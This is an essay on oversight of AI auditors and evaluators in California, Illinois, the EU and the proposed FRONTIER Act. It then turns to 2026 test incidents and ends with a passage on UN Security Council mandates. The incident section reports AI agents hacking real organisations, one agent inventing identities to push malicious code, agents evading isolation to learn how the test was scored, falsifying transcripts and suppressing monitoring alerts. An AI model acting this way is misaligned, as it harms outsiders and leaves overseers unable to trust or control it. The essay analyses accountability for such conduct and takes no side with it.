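AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, requires auditors to register with the agency before they offer or conduct a "covered AI audit". The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2029, under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already obliges large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so checking whether they do would probably count. A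 test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not, so some of the most important evaluators may never need to register.

Registration involves little vetting. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

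AB 1405 sets stricter rules for the audit itself. Auditors may not review their own work, or take a job if they have an interest that would reasonably impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer, had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from accepting employment with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting it only while the audit is under way.

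The report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gap in access. AB 1405 would not have stopped the developer in the hospital case from cutting that description, because the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited. Neither is required to publish it or send it to the state.

The agency can investigate complaints about an auditor, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who complain. The agency can refer a case to the Attorney General, and it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about those accountants. That makes it easier for the big accounting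 firms to enter the market, even if they know little about AI.

### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois, unlike California, requires large AI developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. It is the first state to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

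Earlier laws mostly required developers to describe their own risk management. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit as a move from disclosure to verification, which it is, but the verification is limited. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its framework, but a developer that committed to little may pass easily.

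The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a vendor's summary of the law. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, by seeking civil penalties.

Illinois does not appear to license auditors, so it has no licence to revoke. Developers also cannot rely on California's vetting at first. The Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028, the same month California must settle how it will designate verifiers, and California's registry does not become compulsory until a year later. Developers will probably hire their first auditors before any state has vetted them.

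### The European Commission appoints its own experts

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can choose the evaluator in some cases, instead of the developer. Article 92 lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, which are those serious enough to affect the Union at large. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and they must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

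Article 92 does not specify who is accountable for an expert's error. The Commission is the natural candidate, because the expert works on its behalf and the Commission decides how to act on the findings. If a mistaken evaluation led the Commission to order a sound model withdrawn from the market, the developer could challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

Someone injured by a model that the expert had wrongly found safe would have a harder case. The EU's treaties oblige it to compensate for damage caused by its institutions and their servants, but its courts generally require a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule meant to protect individuals. An honest mistake in a difficult test might not qualify. If the EU had to pay, its contract with the expert would probably determine whether it could recover the money from the expert.

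Most outside evaluation in Europe will come instead from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. They can skip the outside testing if a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The developer chooses the evaluator and remains responsible for complying with the Act, whatever the evaluator concludes.

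### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would come closest to Hadfield and Clark's design. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would set requirements according to a developer's size. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. One with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself and the company's safety practices are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

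An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, departed materially from its plan or relied on methods that had become obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This exception would give verifiers good reason to document their concerns.

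Verifiers' reports would be harder to suppress than those of the evaluators working inside OpenAI. A verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. Developers could redact the published version to protect trade secrets, security and several other interests. But federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary, who could read the original, to review redactions they considered excessive.

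Verifiers would also have seven days to file another report if new information undermined an earlier favourable one. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that findings lapse when their assumptions fail. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Both deadlines start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so they would do little to speed up a verifier that was slow to investigate. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, which would help if the government noticed the danger first.

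A verifier could not stop a model on its own, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, then issue 90-day orders, renewable on a new finding. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

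Fathom, which also promoted SB 813, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard without freezing a testing method into law. Leaving the methods open is sensible, given how fast tests go out of date. But the standard is vague. The bill treats a model's safeguards as acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of each into account. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to decide what outcome the public should get. Unless regulations make the test more precise, private verifiers would decide much of it. (The Constitution may limit how much of such a decision Congress can hand to private bodies.)

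The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers related to catastrophic risk audits. Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement. California's registry has a better chance of surviving because it imposes duties on auditors rather than developers.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action by September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it expires, and a member of the next Congress would have to introduce it again.

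Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which divides the work differently but also includes a duty to report imminent risk within 72 hours. Such a law would govern Anthropic itself, which makes its support for the duty notable but also gives it a stake in how the rest of the law is written.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed that the National Security Agency review models. Developers then could not choose a lenient auditor, and the reviewer would not depend on their fees. But the agency works largely in secret, so the public might learn less from its review than from a redacted audit. Suing the government over a careless review would also be difficult. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court barred claims that federal officials had been negligent in certifying aircraft, because Congress had protected discretionary decisions of that kind from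 lawsuits.

### What each scheme leaves open

| | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: Article 92 | FRONTIER Act (proposed): licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits the auditor? | Government Operations Agency | Apparently nobody | European Commission | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who chooses and pays it? | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The Commission chooses and presumably pays | The developer |
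| What does it report, and to whom? | Results and limitations, to the developer; verifiers also report their methods to the state | Compliance; the developer publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state | Results of the evaluation, to the Commission | Weaknesses and fixes, to the Under Secretary and the developer together; the developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Who can revoke its status? | Government Operations Agency | Apparently nobody | Presumably the Commission | Under Secretary of Commerce |
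| Who can stop a model? | Nobody under these laws | Apparently nobody; the Attorney General can seek penalties | The Commission | Secretary of Commerce |
| Can an injured person sue the auditor? | Only under ordinary law | Only under ordinary law | Unclear; the Union is the likelier defendant | For catastrophic harm, only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct |

In the hospital case, the evaluator's mandate was vague, the public could not see how the evaluator had worked, no forum had power over the developer, and the patients had no clear remedy. California would help clarify the mandate by requiring auditors to record the scope and limits of their work, but its two laws leave the other three problems unsolved. Illinois would let the public see part of the report and give the Attorney General something to enforce. But its audits will be only as precise as the frameworks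 developers write for themselves, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue, according to LegiScan's summary.

Article 92 deals with the mandate and the forum, because it lets the European Commission set an expert a definite task and act on the answer. It does not oblige the Commission to publish the evaluation, and compensation would be hard to win. The FRONTIER Act would create an even more specific power to stop a model, and the public would see a redacted report. However, its test of acceptable risk would leave the mandate vague, and it would leave the patients worse off in one respect, because it would protect the verifier from most lawsuits.

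### Can an injured person sue the auditor?

Neither California law grants auditors immunity, but a patient who sued one might still lose. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that a financial auditor generally owes a duty of care in negligence only to its client. The plaintiffs in that case were investors who had lost money, and a court might treat physical injury differently. The answer will remain uncertain until someone brings a case against an AI auditor.

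Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune from claims over any catastrophic risk that later materialised. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. People who lost only property would have no claim against the verifier, even if it had acted wilfully.

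There is a reasonable argument for giving evaluators some protection from liability. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and one judgment on that scale could bankrupt an evaluator. But unlike the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose, the bill would also protect licensed auditors who were careless, as long as they did not commit wilful misconduct. It prohibits verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but the fines in the same section apply only to developers. The main sanction for a bad verifier would be the loss of its licence, which would not compensate anyone harmed.

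The verifier might also be easier to sue over a small disaster than a large one, because its immunity covers catastrophic risks. If a mistake let criminals attack one hospital and harm several patients, the immunity might not apply, and those patients could try an ordinary negligence claim against the verifier. If the same mistake let criminals attack 30 hospitals and injure hundreds of people, the verifier would probably be immune. Those patients could still sue the developer, because the bill doesn't give developers the same protection.

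## Who answered when tests of AI models harmed outsiders?

The hospital attack is invented, but in 2026 AI models did break into real organisations' computer systems during tests of how dangerous the models were. A contractor ran some of these tests for developers, a government institute ran another, and OpenAI ran the most damaging one itself. The affected organisations had not agreed to any of this.

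All the tests measured hacking ability. In a typical one, a model attacks a fictional company on a simulated network and must retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it got in. The tester usually switches off safeguards that would block such work in the public version, to learn what the model can do without them. Everyone else then depends on the tester to keep the model contained.

### Irregular's misconfigured tests

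Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, provides simulated networks to leading AI developers. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its Claude models had reached the internet during tests in Irregular's environment and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of what it calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

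In the most serious case, a model took credentials from a company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it stole there to go further into the company's network. The oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while the newest stopped once it recognised this.

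The earliest incidents date from April, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped its cyber tests on 23 July when it saw the first signs of trouble, and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations four days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had detected nothing. An organisation that doesn't know about an attack can't demand an explanation, so until late July nobody was asking anyone to account for these incidents.

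Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI reported its case, which was separate from the Hugging Face attack, on 4 August (ComplexDiscovery, *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*).

The developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. Irregular replied that this "wasn't a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" (a sandbox is a sealed-off test environment) and that there were no "current open issues". According to Anthropic, the first claim is accurate. But it isn't much of a defence for the people responsible for the environment, because if the models did not have to break out, somebody had left the environment open.

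It is hard to say who was accountable for the harm. Anthropic wrote the instructions, while Irregular supplied the environment and chose a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed the test records more thoroughly, and that somebody should have checked every route to the internet beforehand. It does not say whether its contract with Irregular assigned that check to either company.

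Anthropic accepted responsibility in a guarded way. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to repairs without conceding how much of the fault was its own.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

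In the worst incident, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. The dates support this, since the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

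AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. In its account, published on 4 August according to Cyber Daily, AISI admits its own mistakes. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and an error in some of the instructions led agents to believe that they could not solve the task legitimately. AISI notified GitHub, the platform where much of this happened, and other affected parties, and helped to remove what the agents had left behind.

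AISI did not try to blame Anthropic or OpenAI, although their models had carried out the actions. Unlike Irregular, AISI also answers to Parliament, through the ministers responsible for government bodies. However, METR will conduct the outside review that AISI announced, and the two were still working out what it would cover.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI alone was to blame for the Hugging Face attack, because it ran the test, built the environment and turned off the models' cyber safeguards. It had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

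The attack began on 11 July and lasted about two and a half days. By OpenAI's own account, it realised it had lost control only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026).

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also said the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". That may be true of the attack itself, but people at OpenAI chose the models, the environment and the level of monitoring, and a forum would want to ask about those choices.

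| | Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | AISI's test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it? | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | AISI | OpenAI |
| Who set the conditions? | Both companies | AISI | OpenAI |
| Who noticed? | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest incidents | AISI, within three days | Hugging Face |
| Who disclosed it, and when? | Anthropic, a week after finding the first signs | AISI, a week after detection | OpenAI, ten days after the attack began |
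| Who accepted blame? | Anthropic, in guarded terms | AISI | OpenAI admitted that the attack happened and promised fixes, but objects to being singled out |
| Who investigated, and who invited them? | Anthropic and Irregular; Anthropic planned a METR review | AISI, which also planned a METR review | OpenAI, which invited METR, Redwood Research and CrowdStrike; later, state and federal officials acted on their own authority |
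| Has anyone received compensation? | Anthropic mentions help with repairs but no payment | AISI mentions none | Unclear |
| Has anyone faced a penalty? | None reported | None reported | None so far; California is suing |

### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI published its report on the attack on 26 August. METR and Redwood published their own 91-page report the same day, more than twice as long as OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had also brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check its main findings.

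Two METR employees and one from Redwood conducted the outside investigation, which was separate from the two groups' review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR says the extra visits greatly improved the report, and a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to offer them.

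But the investigators had little chance to judge OpenAI itself. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later one in which agents compromised the company's own infrastructure. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The report therefore explains in great detail what the agents did but covers little of what a regulator would want to ask the company.

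METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. No human team could have read so much material in six days, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that its own agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had lied. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

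OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a broad description of the investigation's scope and terms. A note at the top of the report says that, except where the text indicates otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. But METR depends on good relations with developers and worried that the report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. In a footnote, it admits that these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

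That is a candid admission that few evaluators would have made. It shows how an invitation can influence a report even when no one is paid and the company behaves well.

The investigators had no power to compel OpenAI to cooperate. They could ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems or run the model that had led the attack, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted developers to grant the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. METR itself wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.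 METR had by then documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving at major developers.

Anthropic and AISI also turned to METR. A developer, a government institute and a developer using a contractor all wanted the same small nonprofit to review their failures, and each would negotiate the terms. METR's expertise makes it an obvious choice, but if it misjudges how agents behave or is too lenient with the organizations it reviews, it could repeat the error in all three reviews.

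### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

In August, a coalition of states, acting on its own initiative, wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the attack as a failure to test the technology responsibly. Alabama went further the same month and issued a subpoena, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

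The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and demands internal records on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency also intends to make senior executives testify under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. METR could ask for interviews but could not compel testimony. The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law.

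California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. He also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, which means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

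Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes from the company's reports to the state and does not mean its agents carried out 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that all the leading developers have found in their own models. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, and to stronger safeguards. The other incidents that summer lend some support to its complaint of unequal treatment, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI in particular missed warning signs and misled the public.

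California and OpenAI also dispute whether the company has handed over enough evidence, which may matter as much as who is to blame. California alleges that OpenAI met its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If California is right, three invited researchers got over a thousand unredacted transcripts in a few days, while a state with the power to demand documents got very little in two months. A company may well be more open with researchers whose questions it has agreed in advance than with an official who may use the answers in court. But the official can ask a judge to order the company to produce the rest.

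The suit also relies partly on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers may conclude that they should publish less, at least where no law requires disclosure.

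If California wins, the most important remedy would probably be a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalties could be small, because California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, roughly what METR used in free credits. A court could count the violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

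### Did hiring a contractor change who had to answer?

Anthropic still had to answer for the incidents even though it had hired a contractor, Irregular. It disclosed them, contacted the victims and later received a federal subpoena. None of these subpoenas or lawsuits targets Irregular, whose main risk seems to be losing customers. Anthropic thanked Irregular for its help and said it looked forward to working with the firm further, but promised to check its vendors more rigorously.

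The contract made the explanation less clear. Two companies could attribute the failure to a misunderstanding, and outsiders still cannot tell who should have checked the connection. OpenAI had no such partner in the Hugging Face incident and now faces the most serious legal action. That should not be attributed to the lack of a contractor, because OpenAI's attack was also far larger and California alleges a long pattern of other incidents.

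The developer does not always answer for its model. In AISI's case, Anthropic's model took most of the unsanctioned actions, but AISI explained them because it had designed the test for its own purposes. In all three cases, the body that wanted the test gave the public account, regardless of who supplied the model or the environment. A court might divide responsibility differently.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for harm from any resulting hacks, according to The News International. Such a rule would stop a developer from avoiding liability by using a contractor. It would be harder to apply when the developer writes the instructions and the contractor designs the scenario, and it might not cover AISI.

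Meanwhile, much of the burden fell on the outsiders. Hugging Face had to detect and deal with an attack by hundreds of agents, a security company lost control of its credentials, and a software maintainer had to fend off invented people. California's penalties would go to public funds, and an order for OpenAI to return money it gained might not cover what its victims spent on repairs. Victims could bring their own claims, but only if they knew what had happened to them. When Anthropic published its account, it was still trying to reach the third organisation its models had broken into.

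## What control does the UN Security Council keep when it authorises others to use force?

The UN Security Council has authorised states to use force on its behalf since 1950. Five of its 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and any of them can veto a decision. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation.

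The Charter's drafters expected the Council to have its own forces. Under Article 43, states would sign agreements placing troops at its disposal, and a committee of the permanent members' military chiefs would direct those troops. Chesterman (2025) writes in *Untied Nations?* that no state ever agreed to put forces under the Council's command. *Revitalising UN Collective Security* (2024) reports that in 1992 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali proposed reviving the agreements, but that member states did not take up the idea.

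The Council can decide that somebody should use force, but as Chesterman points out, its authorisations came to depend on some state or group of states being willing to lead. A government that is about to pay for a war and risk its own troops will want to run it, and is in a strong position to bargain over the terms. The Council's reliance on such governments weakens its control over them, which makes this an unusually acute case of what Abbott and colleagues call the governor's dilemma.

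The Secretary-General appoints the commander of a UN peacekeeping force, who reports to UN headquarters, and member states share the cost through compulsory contributions. Governments still discipline their own soldiers and can bring them home. An authorised coalition has its own generals and money, so its main link to the Council is the text of a resolution.

### Six mandates

| Mandate | Purpose | Named delegate | Time limit | Reporting duty | Who commands? |
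|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions 83 and 84 (Korea, 1950) | Repel the attack on South Korea; restore peace and security in the area | States sending help, under the United States | None | The United States reports "as appropriate" | The United States, which appoints the commander |
| Resolution 678 (Iraq, 1990) | Enforce the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait; restore peace and security in the area | States cooperating with Kuwait | No end date; Iraq had until 15 January 1991 to comply | The states keep the Council "regularly informed" | Not specified; in practice, mainly the United States |
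| Resolution 1031 (Bosnia, 1995) | Carry out the military side of the Dayton peace agreement | States acting through or with NATO | The Council must review the mandate and decide on its future within a year of the force taking over | The states report at least monthly | A unified command; in practice, NATO |
| Resolution 1244 (Kosovo, 1999) | Prevent renewed fighting, disarm Kosovo's rebels and make it safe for refugees to return | States and "relevant international organizations", with substantial NATO participation | 12 months, then continues unless the Council decides otherwise | The Secretary-General reports regularly and includes the force's own reports | A unified command; in practice, NATO |
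| Resolution 1973 (Libya, 2011) | Protect civilians and enforce a no-fly zone, without a foreign occupation force | States that notify the Secretary-General, alone or through regional organisations | None | The states inform the Secretary-General immediately; he reports within seven days, then monthly | Not specified; NATO from 31 March |
| Resolution 2803 (Gaza, 2025) | Stabilise and demilitarise Gaza, protect civilians and train police | The Board of Peace and states working with it | 31 December 2027 | The Board reports in writing every six months | A unified command "acceptable to" the Board, under its strategic guidance |

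The Korean mandate was the loosest. The Council could adopt it only because the Soviet Union was boycotting meetings, and once the Soviet delegate returned in August 1950, he could veto further resolutions. Resolution 84 allowed the American-led command to fly the UN flag but gave the UN no say in running it. The command still exists, and when North Korea asked the UN to dissolve it, Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali replied in 1994 that the decision belonged to the United States.

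Some governments saw the same problem in 1990, when the Council asked navies to enforce its sanctions on Iraq. Colombia's representative objected that the Council was delegating authority without specifying to whom, and that "whoever does receive it is not accountable to anyone". Three months later, the Council passed Resolution 678, which again only loosely defined the group of states it was authorising and asked them only to keep the Council informed.

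By the time of the Bosnian mandate, the Council was asking for monthly reports and had set a date for its own review. It never returned to terms as loose as Korea's, but it did not tighten its control steadily. The Libyan mandate again had no end date.

### What makes an authorisation lawful?

Danesh Sarooshi and Niels Blokker, both international lawyers, worked out conditions for a lawful authorisation around the end of the 1990s. Sarooshi (1999), in *The United Nations and the development of collective security*, treats these mandates as a delegation of the Council's own powers under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to peace. He argues that the Council cannot hand over the decision that a threat to peace exists. It must also define the objective clearly enough for others to tell whether the delegate has exceeded it, require the delegate to report, and keep overall authority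 and control, so that it can change or end the operation at any time. (Judges later borrowed similar language to decide who is legally responsible for what soldiers do.)

Blokker based his argument on the Council's past practice. He concluded that the Council may authorise coalitions to use force. In his view, it had given the coalition against Iraq wide discretion, but had since learned to limit a mandate's purpose and duration and to demand reports, and should keep doing so. He gave more weight to time limits than Sarooshi, who cared most about whether the Council remained in charge.

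Nobody is obliged to apply either list of conditions. No court routinely reviews the Council's resolutions, and the Council has never adopted the conditions as rules. The lists are still a useful test because they were published before Libya and Gaza, so they could not have been tailored to either.

The Bosnian mandate passes on both lists. The Korean mandate fails on both, unless one accepts that the Council only recommended helping South Korea defend itself, which states could lawfully have done anyway. Resolution 678's first purpose, getting Iraq out of Kuwait, is clear, but its second, restoring "international peace and security in the area", could cover almost anything. The Kosovo mandate does well on purpose and reporting but badly on duration. The Libyan mandate had the strictest reporting schedule of the six, and its purpose looked clear at first but proved unclear when states had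 to apply it.

The second half of Resolution 678 led to a dispute 12 years later. In 1991, the coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser later gave the limits of the UN mandate as one reason for not marching on Baghdad. But in 2003, the United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq, arguing that its breach of the ceasefire terms had revived the 1990 authorisation. Most other governments on the Council disagreed. Henderson (2011), in *International Measures for the Protection of Civilians in Libya and Côte d'Ivoire*, wrote that the interpretation of such resolutions had been "the elephant in the room" ever since, though he saw some evidence that the Council had begun to write more specific ones.

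The Council can make a mandate only so specific. The legal scholar Nigel White notes that the Council was meant to be a place for negotiation as well as an executive body. Vague wording lets governments that disagree vote for the same text, and leaves the states that carry out the mandate to decide what the text means.

### The reverse veto

Sarooshi's most demanding condition is that the Council be able to end an operation whenever it wants. David Caron, an American professor of international law, had argued in 1993 that it often cannot. If a resolution has no end date, the authorisation continues until the Council decides to end it, and any permanent member can veto that decision. Caron called this the "reverse veto" because it keeps an existing measure in force, whereas the ordinary veto blocks a new one.

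When an authorisation to use force is open-ended, a permanent member whose troops are doing the fighting can veto any attempt to withdraw it, even if the other 14 Council members want it withdrawn. An end date changes the default without changing the voting rules, because the authorisation then lapses unless the fighting state wins nine votes and avoids a veto.

Kosovo shows how long a mandate can last under the wrong default. Resolution 1244 authorises the security force for an "initial period of 12 months" and lets it continue after that unless the Council decides otherwise. The Council has never done so, although Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and much of the resolution describes a situation that no longer exists. NATO governments had a reason to want this wording, because Russia had opposed their bombing campaign and could have vetoed a renewal each year.

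The worry about end dates is legitimate, because they also give leverage to governments with unrelated grievances. In June 2002, the United States vetoed a draft that would have renewed both the UN police mission in Bosnia and the mandate of the NATO-led force there. It wanted to protect peacekeepers from prosecution by the new International Criminal Court, and had no objection to either mission. The Council extended both missions for short periods until the United States won a one-year exemption for personnel from countries outside the court.

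Caron suggested that the Council could write a different voting rule into the original resolution, so that ending a measure would not need every permanent member's consent. The Council took a milder step in Iraq in 2004, when Resolution 1546 set an expiry for the American-led force's mandate and promised to end it sooner if Iraq's government asked. A permanent member could still have broken that promise with a veto, but only openly and against the wishes of the country its troops were supposed to be helping.

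Most proposals for reforming the veto would not solve the problem of the reverse veto, which stops the Council from changing an earlier decision. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes several initiatives to restrain the veto's use, particularly over mass atrocities, but they respond to gridlock, where vetoes stop the Council from acting at all.

### Libya

In February 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's government began using lethal force against an uprising. By mid-March, its troops were approaching Benghazi, a rebel-held city of several hundred thousand people, and Gaddafi had promised no mercy to those who resisted. On 17 March the Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

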